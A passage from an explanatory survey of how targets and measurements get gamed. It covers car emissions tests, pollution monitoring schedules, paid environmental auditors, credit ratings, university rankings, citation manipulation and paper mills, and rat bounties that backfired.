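Carmakers can also get lower emissions results in the laboratory without breaking the law. In 2009 the European Union set limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. These emissions depend on how much fuel the cars burn. Under the test procedure of the time, a manufacturer could lower the result by leaving off heavy optional equipment, pumping the tyres up hard and running the car at a favourable temperature.

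Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel consumption with what drivers actually used. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a shorter brief on the same research, puts the gap for 2014 models at more than 50% on average. At that gap, a car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use more than 7.5. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. For example, if a manufacturer cut a model's official consumption from 7 litres to 5 while its consumption on the road fell from 7.7 litres to 7, the official saving would be 2 litres and the real one 0.7, so 65% of the official saving would be false.

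Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers, even those the ratings misled, gained from this on balance. Gaming a test costs a manufacturer less than improving an engine, and their simulations suggest that enough of the saving reached buyers through lower prices to outweigh the harm from misleading ratings. If so, buyers had little reason to complain, and the cost fell on everyone harmed by the extra emissions. Reynaert and Sallee put that cost at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

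The European Union introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and new cars now record their own fuel consumption. The European Commission published the first of these data in 2024. They showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them far less often than the test assumed.

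Japanese rules allow heavier cars to use more fuel, and the allowance rises in steps, so carmakers could qualify for a looser standard by adding weight. Suppose that cars under 1,200 kilograms must travel 17 kilometres on a litre and all others only 15. A 1,190-kilogram car that travels 16 kilometres on a litre fails, but it passes if the manufacturer adds 10 kilograms, although the extra weight makes it burn slightly more fuel. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found car weights bunched just above these steps in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of Japanese cars heavier in response, typically by about 110 kilograms. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to the people they hit. American standards depend on the area between a car's wheels, and according to the journalist Ed Crooks, this research was the strongest evidence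 yet that such rules encourage manufacturers to build larger cars.

### Cleaner air on test days

American air pollution rules give whole counties a similar opportunity. If the EPA finds that a county's air exceeds national limits on particles (mainly fine soot and dust), factories there face stricter rules and the local government can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead.

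Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to study the air around 1,193 sites that monitored pollution only one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% fewer particles on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day. When a six-day site closed, the gap disappeared, mostly because pollution rose on the days the site would have monitored.

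A gap of 1.6% is small, but it exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. If ground-level pollution differed by as much all year, a county that recorded exactly 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit at the time, would really have had almost 16. (Satellites measure particles in the whole column of air, and only at about 10:30 in the morning, so this conversion is rough.)

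Somebody must have coordinated the reductions, and Zou points to local governments, which forecast air quality daily and know when their county is in danger of failing. They issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy, and were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. However, the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings cannot explain most of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which often run below full capacity and can presumably postpone some work.

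At sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, but those sites were not chosen at random. Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity to choose a day, but other ways to game the measurements would remain. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for monitors that local agencies shut down on days when they expected bad air, and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

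### Paying one's own auditor

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The court tried to keep auditors honest by limiting how long they could serve one plant and threatening to revoke the licences of those who cheated. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for strictness would lose customers. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a typical plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

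Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
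- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

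Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance. The table shows the share of particle readings from the plants' chimneys that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same bunching just below the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or if the regulator had set a limit that most of them already met. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the engineers found, probably because inventing a figure that just complied was cheaper than measuring one.

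Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, but the table still shows far more auditors' readings just below the limit than the back-checks support. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations in the plants where the new rules applied.

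About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the others. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

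Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest reporting therefore risked punishment mainly for very dirty plants, and if the regulator had never punished anyone, there might have been no reduction at all.

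The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could have collected the higher fee and kept inventing figures, and if plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would still have won business. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant for a cost of $1,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the engineers who made the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

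In China, the central government assigns companies to run cities' air-quality monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that cities then signed other contracts with the company assigned to them, and that pollution dropped around the time of signing. Although cities could not choose the company, these contracts gave it business to lose. The effect on contracts appeared where officials were still eligible for promotion, but not among those aged 58 or older.

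### How credit ratings became a product for issuers

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most ratings. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

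Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so researchers can compare the two. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while it still charged investors, and its ratings rose to about the same level after it began charging issuers. The change in who paid evidently affected S&P's ratings, though this does not show which agency was more accurate.

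For decades, issuers paid for their own credit ratings without any obvious disaster. An agency that rated thousands of companies could risk offending one of them, and investors could compare its ratings with a long record of defaults. But a few large banks brought the agencies a great deal of business in mortgage securities, and investors had little history by which to judge those ratings.

### Turning mortgages into AAA securities

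A bank can make a safe security out of risky loans by deciding who bears the losses first. Suppose that it pools three mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and sells three securities against them. The first security fails if any borrower defaults, the second if at least two do, and the third only if all three do. For simplicity, a mortgage in default pays nothing. If defaults are independent, the chances of failure are:

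- first security: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%
- second security: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%
- third security: 0.1³ = 0.1%

The third security is a hundred times safer than any of the mortgages if defaults are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a national fall in house prices, in which each borrower has a 60% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise each has about a 7.4% chance. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of default, but the third security now fails with a probability of 0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.95 × 0.074³, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high as before. A small error in estimating the chance of a national fall in house prices can therefore make the rating of the safest security badly wrong, even if the agency has judged every borrower correctly.

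Banks also pooled the riskier securities from many such deals and divided the new pool in the same way, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). CDOs produced more AAA securities and depended even more on the assumption about joint defaults. The agencies made their rating models available, so a bank could adjust a pool until it just qualified for the rating it wanted.

### Shopping for a rating

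A bank could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies, hear their preliminary opinions and pay only the agency whose rating it used. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security deserves AA and each agency has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly giving it AAA. With one agency, the bank gets an undeserved AAA 20% of the time. If it can choose from three opinions, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Investors see only the chosen rating and cannot tell how many agencies the bank asked.

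Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added the agency's own temptation in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). A simplified version of their argument compares two amounts. The agency earns a fee F if it gives the security AAA and nothing if it refuses. An undeserved AAA has a probability q of going wrong and costing the agency future business worth R. It gains by inflating the rating if:

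F > q × R

In a housing boom, F rises because banks sell more securities, and q falls because borrowers in trouble can sell their homes or refinance. Ratings should therefore be least reliable when the market is growing fastest. Bolton and his colleagues found that competition between agencies can also make ratings less reliable by giving issuers more opinions to choose from. Inflating ratings is profitable only if some investors take them at face value, which is an assumption of the model.

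*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, compares industries in which Fitch gained market share at different rates. Where Fitch grew faster, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings to corporate bonds, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang objected in 2015 that industries with many Fitch ratings differed in other ways, and found no effect once they accounted for those differences. Their finding weakens the evidence that competition itself lowered rating standards.

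### What went wrong before 2008

Investors lost heavily on AAA mortgage securities when house prices fell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The commission called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed poor models, too few staff, weak oversight, the pursuit of market share and pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings.

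These causes are hard to separate, and bad modelling is the most serious alternative explanation to the conflict of interest. Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities, backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit, before it built a model designed for them in late 2006. Recent data included no large national fall in house prices, and lenders often supplied false information about borrowers. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made terrible mistakes in these conditions.

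In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang found signs that CDO ratings reflected more than honest error. For 916 CDOs, they compared the share that one leading agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. The agency often allowed more than the model did, and its adjustments tended to be largest where the model had allowed least. An analyst who distrusted extreme results might have made such adjustments in good faith, but CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. On average, the AAA portions had only as much protection against loss as the agency's standards required for BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating.

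In a related 2011 study summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones and dealt with their sellers. A bad model shared by the whole agency would not easily explain this. Duflo and colleagues also cite Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

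Ratings shopping, in which banks discard the stricter opinion, was probably not the main problem for CDOs. If it had been, securities rated by only one agency should have done worse than those rated by two. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang found that AAA CDO securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. They argued that each agency had loosened its standards to match its rival, so a second rating offered no protection.

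Some investors also wanted high ratings, whether or not they believed them. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, studied mortgage securities from the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Securities from the largest issuers paid higher interest than similar securities with the same rating from small issuers, and later lost more of their value. Buyers apparently suspected that the agencies had rated their biggest customers' securities too generously, and accepted the extra interest in return for the risk.

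Regulation gave investors a reason to accept inflated credit ratings. American banks needed $4 million of capital for every $100 million of ordinary home loans they held, but only $1.6 million if they held AAA securities backed by similar loans. Other rules and contracts kept many pension funds and insurers out of low-rated bonds. Ratings were opinions about risk, but they also determined what investors could hold, so buyers as well as sellers could benefit from inflated ones. This weakens the case for simply going back to having investors pay for ratings. Agencies had little reason to correct their mistakes because the sellers paid them, and their customers seldom made them do so because of these rules.

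### Settlements and reform

S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law but acknowledged that concern for its relationships with issuers had influenced decisions about when to update its models. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million and acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some securities than the one it had published.

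In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which banks would pay rating agencies up front for reviewing mortgage securities, even if they then chose another agency. This reduced the agencies' incentive to please the banks, though a bank could still look for a better grade elsewhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office to inspect the agencies and told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

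Since the reforms, issuers have still chosen and paid their rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign an agency to each new security of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required only a study, and regulators never created the board. The same three companies still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings.

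### Private credit

The same concern has returned with private credit, which is money that investment funds and other nonbank lenders lend directly to companies. American life insurers hold a growing amount of it, and a better rating reduces the capital they must set aside. Small agencies issue many of these ratings in unpublished letters. The loans often have no market price that could show outsiders that a rating is too high.

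The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state insurance regulators, found that about a hundred private ratings were on average about 2.7 notches higher than its own analysts' grades. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−. The sample was small, and the association's analysts may have been too strict. In October 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements warned that reliance on small agencies could inflate assessments of insurers' investments. The following month Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, compared insurers' use of favourable ratings with the subprime boom, although his bank competes with private lenders.

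Since 1 January 2026, new rules have let the regulators' analysts challenge a rating that seems at least three notches too high. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this gives rating agencies a reason to fear that their ratings will be checked, but the borrower or lender who wants the rating still chooses the agency.

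## University rankings and citation counts

Credit ratings matter partly because regulators write them into their rules, but university rankings have no such backing. US News & World Report, the American magazine that publishes the best-studied rankings, does not employ the deans of the schools it ranks and cannot close a school or cut its budget. But applicants use its lists to choose a school, employers use them to choose recruits, and donors and university presidents read them too. Together, these readers reward a high rank much as a ministry would, although no single reader can abolish a ranking the way a government can drop a bad hospital target.

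### How small differences become ranks

*Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Ryon Lancaster, examines the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings from 1993 to 2003. Reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score, admissions selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding work 20% and the school's resources 15%. The magazine scaled the results so that the top school scored 100. If Yale was the top school with 22 raw points and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Alabama scored 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. The magazine ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers.

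The scores followed a bell curve, so many schools had similar scores in the middle, where the magazine drew the lines between its tiers. A school with 10.5 raw points would have scored 47.7, and several others might have fallen between it and Alabama. About 68% of the numbered schools changed rank each year, which is much faster than law schools change.

Applicants nevertheless took the changes seriously. Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself in different years. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought almost 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with high scores on the law school admission test (LSAT) by 0.13 percentage points and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. The school's acceptance rate fell by 0.2 points.

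By these estimates, a school that fell ten places would lose about 190 applications, attract fewer strong applicants and have to admit a larger share of those who applied. This lowers its selectivity, which is part of the score, so a fall caused by chance can contribute to another. Sauder and Lancaster found evidence that this happened to some schools. But the effect of a single place is small, and they cite a study by Richard Schmalbeck in which a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. Since reputation had the largest weight, the feedback probably exaggerated small differences more often than it ruined good schools.

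### What law schools did about it

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school deans and administrators, who described spending much more on marketing, including glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores. Careers offices shifted their focus from advising students to maximizing the employment figure. In *The discipline of rankings*, they argue that rankings both coerce and seduce schools, which helps to explain why schools that despised the rankings could not ignore them.

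Some law schools responded by gaming the rankings. In 2002 the acting president of the Association of American Law Schools listed several tactics: encouraging applications from people with no chance of admission in order to reject more of them, admitting fewer first-year students and then accepting strong transfer students from other schools, and giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Schools also moved applicants with low LSAT scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its LSAT figures until 2009.

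Law schools had good reason to focus so much of this effort on the LSAT. Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton calculated in 1998 that a school's median LSAT score alone could account for 90% of the differences in rank. Scholarships for high scorers are self-defeating for schools as a group. If two schools each spend an extra million dollars on scholarships to compete for the same students, they may end up with the same ranks as before and less money for poorer applicants.

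A minority of deans defended the rankings. One said that a dean could once "pontificate" about how great his programme was, and that the numbers had made this harder. Students need some way to compare schools, and before 1990 they relied largely on advisers, acquaintances and a few guidebooks.

### False figures at Temple and Columbia

US News relied heavily on unaudited data that schools reported about themselves. Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's business school, conspired with a professor and an employee to send it false figures on how many students had taken the standard admission test, how much work experience they had and how many studied part-time. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*, the online MBA ranked first in the country from 2015 to 2018, and the part-time MBA rose from 53rd to 7th in three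 years. Enrolment grew sharply, bringing in millions of dollars a year.

A jury convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. His two helpers received probation, as TaxProf Blog (2022) reported. Temple agreed to pay former students $4 million in one settlement and nearly $1.5 million in others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). The Supreme Court declined to hear Porat's appeal in June 2025.

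Columbia University's case is less clear-cut. It rose from 18th among American universities in 1988 to 2nd in the 2022 ranking. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Columbia mathematics professor Thaddeus (2022) checked the university's figures against its class directory, government filings and financial statements. Columbia had claimed that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but he put the true share between 62.7% and 66.9%. It had also told the government it spent $3.1 billion on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined, but much of that was the cost of treating patients at its medical centre.

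Thaddeus also objected to the graduation rate used in the ranking, though he had no reason to think the figure false. It left out students who had transferred from other colleges, about 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates, and including them would have lowered Columbia's rate considerably. Transfer students also received less generous financial aid. A university gains nothing in such a ranking by helping a transfer student graduate, just as hospitals gained nothing in England's star ratings by seeing eye patients for follow-up appointments.

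In September 2022 Columbia acknowledged using "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees (*Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets*, 2022). The corrected share of small classes was 57%, lower even than Thaddeus's estimate. Columbia fell back to 18th that month. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a student lawsuit but denied wrongdoing, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The settlement covers about 22,000 former students, who would each get roughly $273 if all applied, according to TaxProf Blog (2025). No court has found that Columbia deliberately falsified anything, but its errors consistently favoured it.

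### Leaving the rankings

On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would leave the U.S. News rankings, in which it had come first every year. Its dean, Gerken (2022), wrote in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* that some of the school's most valuable initiatives "perversely work to lower our scores". One of her complaints was that the formula heavily discounted public-interest jobs funded by law schools themselves. The discount was clearly meant to discourage schools from hiring their own unemployed graduates to improve their figures, as schools had been doing, but it also penalised those that paid graduates to do legal work for the poor.

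Harvard withdrew from the US News law school rankings on the same day as Yale, and Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford soon followed, according to IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022). The schools refused to send data, but US News kept ranking them using other sources. In the next edition, Yale tied for first with Stanford. The following year, 144 law schools answered the magazine's survey, according to the ABA Journal's *Shake-up in US News' 2024 law school rankings*.

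The protest did change the formula. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) gives the old and new weights:

| Category | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, bar exam results and (old formula only) student debt | 26% | 58% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 21% | 10% |
| Resources | 13% | 7% |

The new formula relies more on graduates' employment and bar exam results, which law schools already must publish, so it leaves less room for false reports. It also gives schools less reason to use scholarships to attract applicants with high LSAT scores, but it may make them more reluctant to admit students who might fail the bar exam.

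In September 2023, US News also revised its college rankings. According to CBS News, it dropped five factors, including class size and faculty degrees, the two on which Columbia had admitted errors. Wake Forest University (2023) said that 17 of the 19 factors in the revised rankings were new or reweighted, and complained that it had done well on several of the factors removed. Vanderbilt, which fell from 13th to 18th, also objected. Higher Ed Dive reported that US News added research measures for national universities, including how often other researchers cite a university's publications.

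### Two ways to count citations

The most common citation measure for journals is the impact factor. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years. If it published 100 such articles and they received 200 citations, its impact factor is 2. If the editor persuades researchers to add two references to those articles in each of 50 new papers, the journal has 300 citations and an impact factor of 3.

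Editorials and letters can bring in citations, but they do not count in the denominator of a journal's impact factor, so an editor can also raise it by getting articles reclassified. In 2006 the editors of *PLoS Medicine* wrote that their first impact factor might have been anywhere from under 3 to 11, depending on which articles counted. Self-citation is another easy way to manipulate the figure. In 2007 a small speech-science journal, *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, published an editorial that cited all the journal's recent articles, and its impact factor more than doubled, to about 1.4.

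The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 to measure individual researchers, is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose six papers have 10, 8, 5, 4, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because five of them have at least four citations but only three have at least five. Twenty more citations to her most-cited paper would not change her h-index. If she writes a new paper that cites the two papers with four citations each, five papers will have at least five citations, and her h-index will rise to 5.

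Hirsch pointed out that self-citations affect the h-index less than a total citation count. This holds if the self-citations are scattered at random, but authors can see on a public profile which of their papers are just short of counting toward the index, and cite those. Excluding self-citations would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop two colleagues from citing each other's papers.

Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared physicists' h-indices with the scientific awards they had won. The correlation was about 0.3 in 2010 and had disappeared by 2019. Koltun and Hafner mainly blame papers with hundreds or thousands of authors, each of whom gets full credit for every citation, although economists treat this kind of fall as a sign of gaming.

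### Pressure to cite

Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong's *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012) surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about editors who demanded more references to their own journal without naming a relevant article or saying what the manuscript lacked. About one in five of the 6,672 respondents had received such a demand. Editors targeted junior academics more often than full professors. Most respondents thought the practice wrong, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

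A 2010 Italian law required anyone seeking promotion to professor to obtain a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates had to beat the median of existing professors on two of three measures: papers, citations and a version of the h-index. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019) calculated the share of citations to each country's papers that came from papers with an author in that country. This share includes citations between friends in the same country as well as self-citations.

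After the reform, the share of Italy's citations that came from within the country rose faster than in any other member of the G10 group of rich economies, and by 2016 only the United States had a higher share. Growing international collaboration can raise this share without any gaming, because a paper with authors in Rome and Paris counts for both countries, but Italy's collaboration had not grown unusually fast. National totals don't show which researchers did the citing, so Marco Seeber and colleagues (2019) followed individual Italian scientists. They found that self-citation rose most among those with the most to gain, such as assistant and associate professors and people with few citations, which makes a general change in citing habits an unlikely explanation.

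### Buying papers, addresses and citations

Chinese universities paid researchers for papers. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected the payment rules of 100 universities and found rewards from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper, often set by the journal's impact factor. A paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned about $44,000 on average in 2016. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan (2011) compared countries in *Changing Incentives to Publish* and found that cash bonuses were associated with 46% more submissions to *Science* but not with more published papers. In February 2020 two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying for papers and to rely less on publication counts when hiring. It is less clear how fully universities have complied.

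A university can also raise its ranking by paying highly cited researchers to affiliate with it, even if they do almost all their research elsewhere. In 2011 *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering prominent foreign scientists about $72,000 a year for a few weeks' work on campus, and asking them to add the university to their entries in a list of highly cited researchers. The Shanghai ranking of world universities bases 20% of each university's score on that list. After the Spanish newspaper *El País* exposed more such arrangements in 2023, the number of listed researchers who gave a Saudi institution as their main employer fell from 109 to 76 in a year.

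Citations can be faked or bought. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim, Fengyuan Liu and colleagues describe inventing a scientist and posting 20 computer-written papers under his name, each citing the other 19. Google Scholar, a free search engine that many universities consult when they hire, counted all 380 citations, which gave him an h-index of 19. The researchers then paid a dealer $300 for 50 more citations, which appeared within weeks in other people's papers. This one purchase shows little about the size of the market.

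Some dealers can deliver citations because they also produce papers. A paper mill is a business that writes research papers, often with invented data or copied images, and sells authorship of them. Its customers include hospital doctors who need publications for promotion but have no time for research. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature doubled about every 15. Some of that growth may be due to more people looking for fakes. They also found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled 1.3% of its articles but about 30% of those it later retracted, which suggests that some mills had help from editors.

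Baptiste Scancar, Adrian Barnett and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles, then applied it to 2.6 million cancer papers. The model flagged almost 10% of them, and the share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% in 2022. Similar wording does not prove fraud. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers, about 100,000 of the 260,000 flagged papers would be genuine. A fixed error rate would not explain the rise, but honest authors increasingly copying a common template might.

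### Metrics against patronage

Italy adopted its thresholds because professors had long been accused of giving posts to relatives and protégés, and citation counts at least take no account of family ties. Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, measured favouritism in Spain, which assigned professors to promotion committees by lottery. Candidates were about 50% more likely to succeed if their committee included their former supervisor or a co-author. Promoted candidates with these ties had weaker research records than other promoted candidates, both before and after promotion, so the committees were not simply using better information about their ability.

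With a threshold in place, an Italian committee could not easily promote a protégé whose figures fell short, but it could still choose its favourites among the candidates who passed. Thresholds therefore help most where committees would otherwise promote people with almost no research, and do the most harm where committees were already choosing well.

Reformers want committees to read the research they assess. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks universities and funders not to use the impact factor to judge individual papers or people. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a European agreement in 2022, promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, to stop inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index, and not to use university rankings when assessing researchers.

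Thousands of organisations have signed DORA and hundreds have joined CoARA, but signing is easy, and there is hardly any evidence on whether signing changes who gets hired. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would abandon the impact factor, more than 170 Dutch academics objected in an open letter that assessments would become more arbitrary. CoARA's first members have until the end of 2027 to finish a round of reviewing and revising their criteria.

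## Bounties, fines and payments that backfire

Italian scientists who cited themselves to win promotion added unnecessary references but did little other harm. Governments take a bigger risk when they pay people to get rid of something, because some may make more of it to collect the payment.

Payments and fines can weaken other motives, such as duty or interest, an effect called crowding-out. This differs from gaming a bounty. A man who breeds rats to claim a bounty on them is responding to money as economists expect, whereas crowding-out would mean that the bounty made him less willing to catch rats.

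### When it pays to make more of the problem

Suppose a city pays a bounty b for each dead rat. It costs a hunter k, in time and trouble, to catch a wild rat, and it costs a breeder c to raise one. People will hunt only if b is larger than k, and they will breed rats only if b is larger than c. The bounty therefore gets rid of rats without creating any if:

k < b < c

Suppose it costs 2 cents to catch a wild rat and 5 cents to breed one. A bounty of 4 cents works because hunting is profitable and breeding isn't. But as hunters kill the rats that are easiest to find, the cost of catching one rises, and hunting stops once it reaches 4 cents. If the remaining rats cost 7 cents each to catch and the city raises the bounty to 8 cents, a hunter makes 1 cent on each rat and a breeder makes 3. A bounty can therefore be safe at the start of a campaign and backfire when the campaign has nearly succeeded.

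### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in India

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China, and brown rats had moved into the city's new sewers. The officials hired rat-catchers and then, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, offered anyone one cent per rat. The historian Michael Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that a file in the French colonial archives called "Destruction of Animals in the City" held about a hundred forms listing the rats killed each day from April to July. The daily count began at a few hundred, often reached 7,000 to 14,000, and once passed 20,000.

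Officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they paid for tails. After about three months they discovered live rats without tails outside the city, and then rat farms in suburban villages, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam. Paying for tails had made the bounty easier to game, because a rat without a tail can still have young.

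The evidence for the farms is good but limited. The file contained figures without an explanation, and Vann spent years piecing the story together from memoirs, medical records and other archives. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* calls the paper trail disorganised and incomplete, and the magazine's two articles give different June dates for the peak. Nobody knows what share of the tails came from farms.

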